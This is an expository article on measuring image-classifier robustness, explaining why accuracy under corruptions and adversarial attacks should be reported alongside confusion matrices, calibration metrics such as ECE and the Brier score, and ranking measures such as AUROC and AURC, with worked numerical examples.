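# Reporting calibrated confidence and confusion matrices alongside accuracy when testing classifier robustness

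## What accuracy under attack or corruption measures, and what it leaves out

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is how well it keeps doing this when inputs differ from the data it learned from, for example because fog or compression has degraded an image, a hospital has bought a new scanner, or an attacker has altered the pixels. Researchers usually report robustness as accuracy, the share of these inputs that the classifier gets right. Accuracy doesn't show how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers or which classes it confused. Two older tools supply this information: calibration measures, which compare the classifier's confidence with how often it is right, and the confusion matrix, which counts how often it mistakes each class for each of the others.

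### From an input to a prediction

For each input, a neural network with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21 after rounding, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts cat with confidence 0.66.

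Doubling all three logits keeps cat as the top class but raises the confidence to 0.86. Multiplying the logits by any positive constant preserves the order of the classes, so the classifier makes the same decision on every input, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Accuracy depends only on those decisions. Two networks can therefore have identical accuracy on a fixed set of images even if one's confidence is barely above the minimum possible, $1/K$ for $K$ classes, and the other's is close to 1.

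Accuracy also does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. A confusion matrix does, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the images of the row's class that the classifier placed in the column's class. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is the diagonal total divided by the number of images. Dividing one diagonal cell by its row total gives class recall, the share of that class's images that the classifier gets right. The lowest class recall is the worst-class accuracy. With ten classes, there are 90 cells off the diagonal, each counting a different kind of mistake.

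Some of those cells matter far more than others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

### Corruptions, real-world shifts and attacks

Robustness testers first measure accuracy on clean data, meaning test inputs from the same source as the training data, and then measure how much it drops when the inputs change.

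*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard corruption sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Researchers are not supposed to train models on these corruptions, because the sets are meant to test models on damage they have not seen.

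Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize their results as the mean corruption error. For each corruption type, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the total for AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the baseline. They then average the 15 ratios and express the result as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, with ratios for individual corruptions ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. When they counted only the errors that corruption added to each model's clean error rate, many of the later networks did worse than AlexNet. The choice of average can therefore reverse a comparison based on accuracy alone. They also built a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure how often a prediction changes as an image changes in tiny steps. They deliberately avoided using predicted probabilities in that benchmark because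 models differ in calibration.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity more than robustness, because huge collections of web images used for training already contain blur, noise and compression. Their replacement uses six artificial distortions, including mosaics, stickers and a checkerboard of light and dark patches, each at five intensities. The accuracies of nine models pre-trained on web-scale data had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on the new set, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. The best models now match or beat the best human observers on it.

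A real-world shift comes from new data rather than edits to existing images. A model trained on scans from some hospitals receives scans from another, or a wildlife classifier gets pictures from a camera in a new valley. The equipment, lighting and backgrounds differ from those in training. Small-scale examples for CIFAR-10 include CIFAR-10.1, a fresh sample of images, and CINIC-10, which draws on a different image source. A real-world shift can also change the proportion of images in each class, which a corruption set preserves. For example, a new hospital may see more of one disease and less of another.

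An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes a particular model fail. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, most commonly by capping how much each pixel can change. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues call such limits, together with the attacker's goals and knowledge, a threat model. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

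Three attacks recur in the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It computes how the model's loss $L$ (its training penalty for a wrong answer) changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
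- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times at a smaller size, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack of its kind.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that works, and one uses no gradients at all.

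Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was never meant as a strong test and that nobody should use it as the only one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size. Testers instead run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. The bound can be very loose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) describes a defence whose original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and giving the gradient-free attack 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, they got a lower figure than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop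 was more than ten percentage points.

Accuracy on a corruption set averages over corruptions that weren't chosen to fool the model, while robust accuracy measures how often the model is right under the worst change allowed within a budget, so a score of 60% on one is hardly comparable to 60% on the other.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images as training proceeds and fit the model to the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

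$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ in the allowed set $S$ that most increases the loss on image $x$ with true class $y$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average of that highest loss. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept 46% accuracy against PGD.

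### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

A constructed example shows how much accuracy leaves out. Three classifiers each score 60% under the same shift on a test set of ten classes with 100 images each. To keep the arithmetic simple, each classifier has one fixed confidence for its right answers and one for its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Images right, of 1,000 | Class recall | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
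|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60% in all ten classes | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| B | 600 | 60% in all ten classes | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| C | 600 | 100% in six classes, 0% in four | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A's user can set a threshold at, say, 0.75, accept every prediction above it and send the rest to a person. The person checks 400 images, and the 600 automatic decisions are all correct. Real classifiers never separate right and wrong predictions this cleanly, but a partial separation still saves work. The threshold works even though A is not well calibrated. Predictions at confidence 0.55 should be right 55% of the time, but A's are never right. The threshold works because A's wrong predictions have a confidence of 0.55 and its right ones 0.97. Ranking quality measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

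No threshold helps with B, because any cut-off accepts either all 1,000 predictions or none. The user could use a labelled sample of the shifted images to find that B is right 60% of the time, then lower its confidence to 0.60 for every prediction. B's confidence would then match its accuracy on average, but it still wouldn't show which predictions are wrong. The sensible choices are to have a person check every prediction or to stop using B while the shift lasts.

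C has exactly B's confidences, so a calibration measure cannot distinguish the two, but their confusion matrices can. Suppose the classes are those of CIFAR-10 and C fails on birds, cats, deer and dogs. The user's best response depends on which labels C gives the 400 images it gets wrong. If C only confuses those four animals with one another, every prediction of the other six classes is right, so the user can accept those predictions and review the rest. But if C labels 200 of the failed images as frogs and 200 as horses, only 100 of the 300 images labeled frog are frogs. The user could see this in the off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix but not in a list of class recalls, because recall for frogs is 100% in both cases.

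C's accuracy is also the most sensitive of the three to the mix of classes. Overall accuracy is the sum, over classes, of each class's share of the inputs times its recall. If recall within each class holds, A and B score 60% whatever the mix, but C would score 100% in a place where none of its four bad classes occurs and 0% in a wildlife survey made up only of those classes. C's developer can at least collect more shifted images of those four animals, while A's and B's developers have no particular classes to target.

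### Sorting classifiers by accuracy and confidence together

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple way to read accuracy and confidence under attack side by side. They sort classifiers into four types, from best to worst:

| Type | Accuracy under attack | Confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | high | high |
| Reliable | high | low |
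| Unreliable | low | low |
| Misleading | low | high |

The order reflects a shift from confidence in correct predictions to confidence in incorrect ones. An "unreliable" classifier makes many mistakes, but its low confidence gives the user some warning. A "misleading" one makes as many mistakes but gives the user no warning, because its confidence is high even when it is wrong.

In one of their experiments, they trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's internal coefficients small. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at increasing strength. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so accuracy alone could not rank the networks, but the confidence curves stayed well apart. In a later comparison, they rated two ordinary network designs as misleading. Two designs with a different final layer lost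 confidence as the attack grew stronger and were rated at least one level higher. They deliberately chose a weak attack to keep the contrasts visible, so these results support looking at both quantities but are poor evidence of how any of the designs would fare against PGD or AutoAttack.

Goodfellow and colleagues had reported both error rates and average confidence six years earlier, when they introduced FGSM. On MNIST with large perturbations, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of attacked digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper design of the period, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. The maxout network had the lower error rate, but it would have been worse for someone relying on low confidence as a warning. Adversarial training cut the error rate of a maxout network to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the digits it still misclassified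 was 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues called those predictions "unfortunately still highly confident".

The four types have three weaknesses as a reporting scheme. First, "high" and "low" are matters of judgement. At 60% accuracy, classifier A would probably count as unreliable and B as misleading, but someone used to adversarial benchmarks might call 60% high. Second, a classifier with 80% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.99 would count as "robust", although it is badly overconfident. Calibration is a stricter standard because it requires confidence to match accuracy. Third, the scheme ignores classes, so B and C are assigned the same type.

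### What the leaderboards rank

RobustBench is a public leaderboard where researchers compare defences under fixed conditions. It ranks models in its main CIFAR-10 table by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced for a model. The second-place model scores higher under AutoAttack than the first-place model, 75.28% against 73.71%, but ranks below it because a further attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

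In April 2026 the table had 99 entries, the newest from 2024. The leader had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. A normally trained network was last, with 94.78% and 0.0%. For CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%. A separate RobustBench table covers CIFAR-10 corruptions, where the score is plain accuracy averaged over corruption types and severities. In August 2025 it showed two models tied at 92.78% and the normally trained network at 73.46%. The same kind of network therefore loses about a fifth of its accuracy under corruptions such as fog, noise and blur, and all of it under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

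Besides these scores, the attack tables list clean accuracy, whether the AutoAttack result may be unreliable, whether the developers used extra training data, the network design and the publication venue. The corruption table has much the same columns, without the attack-specific ones. None of these tables has a column for confidence or for individual classes, so classifiers A, B and C would tie.

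Croce and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, report in the accompanying paper that most of the adversarially trained models they tested were underconfident on clean data and that robust accuracy varied widely between classes. They caution that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because the benchmark's attacks and corruptions may not represent every realistic threat. They released more than 80 of the models for download, so anyone choosing between two entries can run them and compute the confidences and confusion matrices missing from the tables.

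## How to measure whether confidence can be trusted

A user who reads a confidence of 0.7 as a 70% chance of being right relies on calibration. A user who accepts the most confident predictions and checks the rest relies only on ranking quality. A classifier can have either property without the other, so they need separate measures.

### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

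$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of all predictions with confidence 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. Nobody can check this directly on a test set, because confidence varies continuously and few images share exactly the same value. Testers therefore group predictions with similar confidence:

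1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal intervals, called bins. Fifteen is a common choice.
2. For each bin $B_m$, compute the share of its predictions that are right, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, and their mean confidence, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$.
3. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions.

The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

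$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on clean data and another 1,000 on corrupted data, and uses only two confidence values.

| Test data | Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy in bin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 800 | 760 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.65 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0 |
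| Corrupted | 0.95 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted | 0.65 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0 on clean data and 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.25 on corrupted data. Accuracy fell from 89% to 58%. Mean confidence also fell as 200 predictions moved to the lower bin, but only from 0.89 to 0.83, far too little to match the drop in accuracy.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The two clean bins lie on the diagonal. The corrupted ones lie below it, at (0.95, 0.70) and (0.65, 0.40), which indicates overconfidence. Points above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so it needs a histogram next to it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, overlays two histograms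 under each diagram, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The less the histograms overlap, the better confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, rather than the average gap. On the corrupted data it is 0.25, the same as the ECE. One more wrong prediction at confidence 0.45, alone in its bin, would raise the MCE to 0.45 but leave the ECE at 0.25 after rounding. *Socrates Loss* (2026), which proposes a way to train calibrated classifiers, omits MCE from its results because the metric is unstable when bins contain few predictions.

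### What confidence on wrong answers can and cannot show

Reports often give the mean confidence on wrong predictions. It has an exact relation to calibration. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $e = 1 - a$ the error rate, $c_W$ the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and $s_R$ the mean shortfall from 1 on right predictions. A right prediction with confidence 0.95 has a shortfall of 0.05. Mean confidence over all predictions is then

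$$\bar{c} = c_W\,e + (1 - s_R)\,a$$

and subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

$$\bar{c} - a = c_W\,e - s_R\,a$$

On the corrupted data, the 420 wrong predictions have a mean confidence of 0.779, and the 580 right ones fall short of a confidence of 1 by 0.133 on average. Averaged over all 1,000 predictions, the wrong ones add 0.327 to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and the right ones subtract 0.077. The gap is therefore 0.25, which matches the mean confidence of 0.83 minus the accuracy of 0.58.

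The absolute value of this difference is a lower bound on ECE. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the signed gaps in all the bins, while ECE is the weighted sum of their absolute values, so ECE can't be smaller than the absolute difference. The two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction, as in the example, but ECE is larger when overconfidence in some bins offsets underconfidence in others. If half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75 but the ECE is 0.20. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves the bound for the exact, unbinned ECE.

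Wenger and colleagues call $c_W$ "overconfidence" and $s_R$ "underconfidence". This differs from the usual meaning and is confusing, because a perfectly calibrated classifier can have plenty of both. In the clean data above, the ECE is 0 and the mean confidence on the 110 wrong predictions is 0.76. The adversarially trained maxout network had a mean confidence of 81.4% on the digits it got wrong, but its overall mean confidence would still have matched its accuracy if it had averaged about 82% on the digits it got right. High confidence on errors is a problem for the user whether or not the classifier is calibrated, but you also need the error rate and the confidence on right predictions to show miscalibration.

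### The Brier score, negative log-likelihood and proper scoring rules

Two other measures use the probabilities of all $K$ classes and need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the probability $p_{i,y_i}$ that the classifier gave to the true class of each input:

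$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_{i,y_i}$$

If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox, and the photograph shows a cat, the Brier score is 0.18 and the NLL is 0.42. If it shows a fox, the scores are about 1.3 and 2.3. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit, so a single prediction that gives the true class a probability near zero can dominate the average.

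Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. For an event with probability $q$ and a forecast $p$, the expected squared error is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p - q)$, so the expected error is lowest at $p = q$. Absolute error is not proper, because its expected value is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$. For an event with a 70% chance, this is lowest at $p = 1$, which rewards a forecaster for exaggerating.

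A proper score splits into a calibration part and a part often called refinement, which measures how much uncertainty would remain if the calibration were perfect. If we treat confidence as a forecast that the prediction is right, its squared error on the corrupted data is 0.2845. The calibration part is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.25² = 0.0625. The refinement part is the mean of accuracy times error rate within each bin, 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.222.

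*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends the calibration part of the Brier score as a "binning-free" replacement for ECE. The full Brier score can be computed without bins, but separating out its calibration part requires knowing the accuracy at each confidence level. When confidences are continuous, estimating that accuracy requires bins or some kind of smoothing.

### Temperature scaling

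Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were far more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, and a 110-layer network had one of 16.53%. Training minimizes NLL, and once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the NLL further by raising the network's confidence in those classifications. This extra confidence carries over to new images where it isn't justified.

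Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the cat's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.50. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class is predicted, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the $T$ with the lowest NLL on a held-out set of labelled images, which takes a fraction of a second.

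Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. It did not help a classifier of Reuters news articles, whose ECE was already 0.85%. More flexible corrections did little better or worse. One of them fits a separate constant for each class, and these came out nearly equal.

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out set resembles the test data, so a temperature fitted on clean data may be wrong under a distribution shift. In the worked example, the clean data would give no reason to change any confidence.

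### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a classifier gives 500 correct predictions a confidence of 0.499 and 500 wrong ones a confidence of 0.501. With 15 equal-width bins, all 1,000 fall into the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, so the ECE is 0. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups and the ECE is 0.501. The effect is milder in real data. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured an ECE of 2.59% for a temperature-scaled ImageNet classifier, while a variant of ECE that adapts its bins to the data gave 5.46% for the same predictions. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual choices, which are bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of predictions.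 With equal widths, most of a confident classifier's predictions fall in the top bin and the other bins are nearly empty.

Small test sets push ECE upwards. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, chance makes the accuracy in each bin too high or too low, and ECE counts both as error. In a bin with four predictions at confidence 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.19 between accuracy and confidence. With 100 predictions, the average gap is 0.04. If every prediction has its own bin, the accuracy of each bin is 0 or 1, and the ECE becomes $c_W e + s_R a$, the sum of the two terms whose difference is the lower bound. For the clean data in the worked example, that would be 0.167 instead of 0. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that without assumptions about the data, nobody can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy.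 A tester comparing two models should at least use the same bins and the same number of images for both.

Errors can also cancel between classes. Suppose a two-class model predicts "cat" 500 times and "dog" 500 times, always with confidence 0.8. All the "cat" predictions are right, but only 300 of the "dog" ones are. Overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is 0, although the model is underconfident about cats and overconfident about dogs. Class-wise ECE exposes this. For each class $k$, the tester bins all inputs by the probability $p_k$ the model gives that class, compares the mean $p_k$ in each bin with the share of inputs that really belong to $k$, and then averages over the classes:

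$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{conf}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

Here it is 0.20. With many classes the figure becomes tiny, because most classes have a probability near zero on most images. It cannot exceed $2/K$, which is 0.002 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can only be compared between models with the same number of classes. Per-class estimates also need more test images than overall ones.

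A more basic weakness is that useless confidences can have a perfect ECE. If a developer replaces every confidence with the classifier's overall accuracy, the ECE is 0 and no prediction changes. Chidambaram and Ge tried this on a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested the result on another 40,000.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
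|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant made the probabilities worse as measured by NLL and the Brier score, even though it looks like the best method by a wide margin on accuracy and ECE alone. The jump in NLL slightly overstates the harm, because the experimenters had to give the other 999 classes some probability and split the remainder equally among them. About nine-tenths of the final NLL comes from images where the true class received one of those tiny shares. The Brier score is less sensitive to that choice.

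The same comparison on the corrupted data from the worked example shows what a proper score adds to ECE. Lowering both confidences by 0.25, to 0.70 and 0.40, gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.222. Setting every confidence to 0.58 also gives an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.244, because it removes the difference between the more and less reliable predictions. Both scores are lower than the uncorrected 0.2845, so a lower Brier score doesn't rule out a constant confidence when the alternative is badly miscalibrated.

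### ECE when accuracy is very low

A strong adversarial attack can reduce accuracy almost to zero, and ECE then turns into a different measure. If every prediction is wrong, the accuracy in every bin is 0, each gap equals the bin's confidence, and the ECE is exactly the mean confidence. More generally, the gap in a bin can differ from its confidence by no more than its accuracy. Averaging over the bins gives

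$$|\mathrm{ECE} - \bar{c}| \le a$$

At 2% accuracy, the ECE is within 0.02 of mean confidence, so it barely measures whether confidence tracks correctness. Its minimum also depends on the number of classes, $K$, because confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. At zero accuracy, the ECE is at least 0.10 for a ten-class model but can be as low as 0.001 for a 1,000-class model.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, warn that ECE is hard to interpret for any model with an accuracy below 50%. They are concerned that a model can have a fairly low ECE even when it is usually wrong and is less confident in its right predictions than in its wrong ones. Suppose an attacked ten-class model gets 800 images wrong at confidence 0.25 and 200 right at 0.21. With 15 bins, both values fall into the same bin, where mean confidence is 0.242 and accuracy is 0.20. The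 ECE of 0.042 would look excellent, but accepting the most confident predictions first would mean accepting all 800 wrong ones before any right one. The inequality above shows that this problem grows gradually as accuracy falls, with no sudden change at 50%.

### Measuring calibration without bins

Several newer measures avoid hard boundaries between bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, average the difference between outcome and confidence over predictions with similar confidence, using a bell curve to give closer ones more weight, and compute the calibration error from the smoothed values. The same smoothing produces a reliability diagram with a continuous line. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says the method is fast and has no settings to choose. It also notes that another measure has the same full name but needs a chosen kernel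 width and is biased near 0 and 1, so a report should specify which one was used.

Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, sorts predictions by predicted probability and compares neighbouring ones. They report that it approximates the true ECE better than binned estimates do.

A more theoretical measure is the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in a predictor's confidence that would make it perfectly calibrated. For the classifier that gave right predictions a confidence of 0.499 and wrong ones 0.501, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every confidence to 0.5 is enough. Its true ECE is 0.501. ECE is discontinuous because a negligible change in confidence can move it from 0 to about 0.5.

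Unfortunately, no finite number of test results is enough to determine this distance, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*. The inputs themselves matter, and a list of predictions and outcomes omits them. A tester can estimate a related quantity called the smooth calibration error. For a forecast $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome $y$, such as whether a prediction is right, it is

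$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\psi(p)\,(y - p)\bigr]$$

where $\psi$ is any weighting function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than $p$ does. The last condition prevents $\psi$ from treating 0.499 and 0.501 very differently, and the smooth calibration error in that example is only about 0.0005. It is always within a factor of two of the lower distance to calibration, the smallest distance compatible with the observed predictions and outcomes. For testers who keep their bins, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that adding the bin widths to the binned error gives an upper bound on the true distance.

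None of this removes the problem of constant confidence. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, smooth ECE was 9.44% for the original model, 2.60% after temperature scaling and 0.18% when every prediction had the same confidence. These values were almost the same as ordinary ECE, because with 40,000 test images binning caused little error. Smoothing matters more when the test set is small or many confidences lie near a bin boundary.

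### Ranking quality

The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for right against wrong predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating right from wrong predictions. In the worked example, the AUROC falls from 0.75 on clean data to 0.65 on corrupted data. Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence on the corrupted data would fix the calibration completely but leave the AUROC at 0.65, because the order of the predictions would stay the same. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class for an image, but it can change the AUROC slightly, because confidence depends on all the logits and so the order of two images in the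 ranking can change.

AUROC ignores accuracy, so it can reward a model for making extra mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore recommended a measure that combines the two. A tester accepts predictions in order of decreasing confidence. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all $N$ steps:

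$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident}}{k}$$

A lower AURC is better. Excess AURC is the AURC minus the value that a perfect ranking would achieve at the same accuracy. The table compares the measures on three orderings of five predictions, three right (R) and two wrong (W). AUGRC, in the last column, is a newer alternative to AURC.

| Order, most confident first | Selective risk at each step | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
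|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R R R W W | 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.08 |
| R W R W R | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| W R R R W | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The last two orderings have the same accuracy and AUROC but very different AURCs. A single error at the top of the list raises the risk to 1 at the first step and keeps it high for several more. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which Jaeger co-wrote, calls this a flaw. In one of its CIFAR-10 comparisons, the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, a few of them with very high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

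Their replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ predictions instead of by the number accepted. It is the average share of inputs that end up both wrong and accepted, and it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1 - \mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. Whether AURC's heavy weighting of high-confidence errors is a flaw depends on the use. Someone who plans to accept only the most confident 5% of predictions has good reason to care about those errors, though the error rate at 5% coverage would be more informative than an average over all coverages.

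A robustness test that lowers accuracy will change excess AURC even if confidence ranks predictions no better or worse than before. Shin and Kim (2026) still make excess AURC their main measure in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* because they consider it comparable between models of different accuracy, and they use AUGRC as a second measure. But if confidence is pure noise, excess AURC on a large test set is $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is accuracy. That is 0.09 at 90% accuracy, 0.31 at 60% and 0.05 at 1%. AUROC is 0.5 in all three cases, so it is the better choice for tracking ranking quality alone.

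Tied confidence scores need careful handling in all of these measures, because many classifiers round their confidence to exactly 1 on a large share of images. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier AURC program put tied predictions in arbitrary order, which added considerable noise. *ShiftGuard* (2026) instead uses the expected risk when tied predictions are ordered at random.

### Good calibration with bad ranking, and the reverse

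We can now apply the measures to classifiers A and B, which are both 60% accurate. A's confidence is 0.97 when it is right and 0.55 when it is wrong. B's confidence is always 0.97, or always 0.60 after correction. For the squared error, we again treat confidence as the predicted probability that the classifier is right.

| Classifier | ECE | Squared error | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
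| B | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B, lowered to 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Anyone choosing by ECE would take the corrected B, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank at all, over A, which is poorly calibrated but ranks perfectly.

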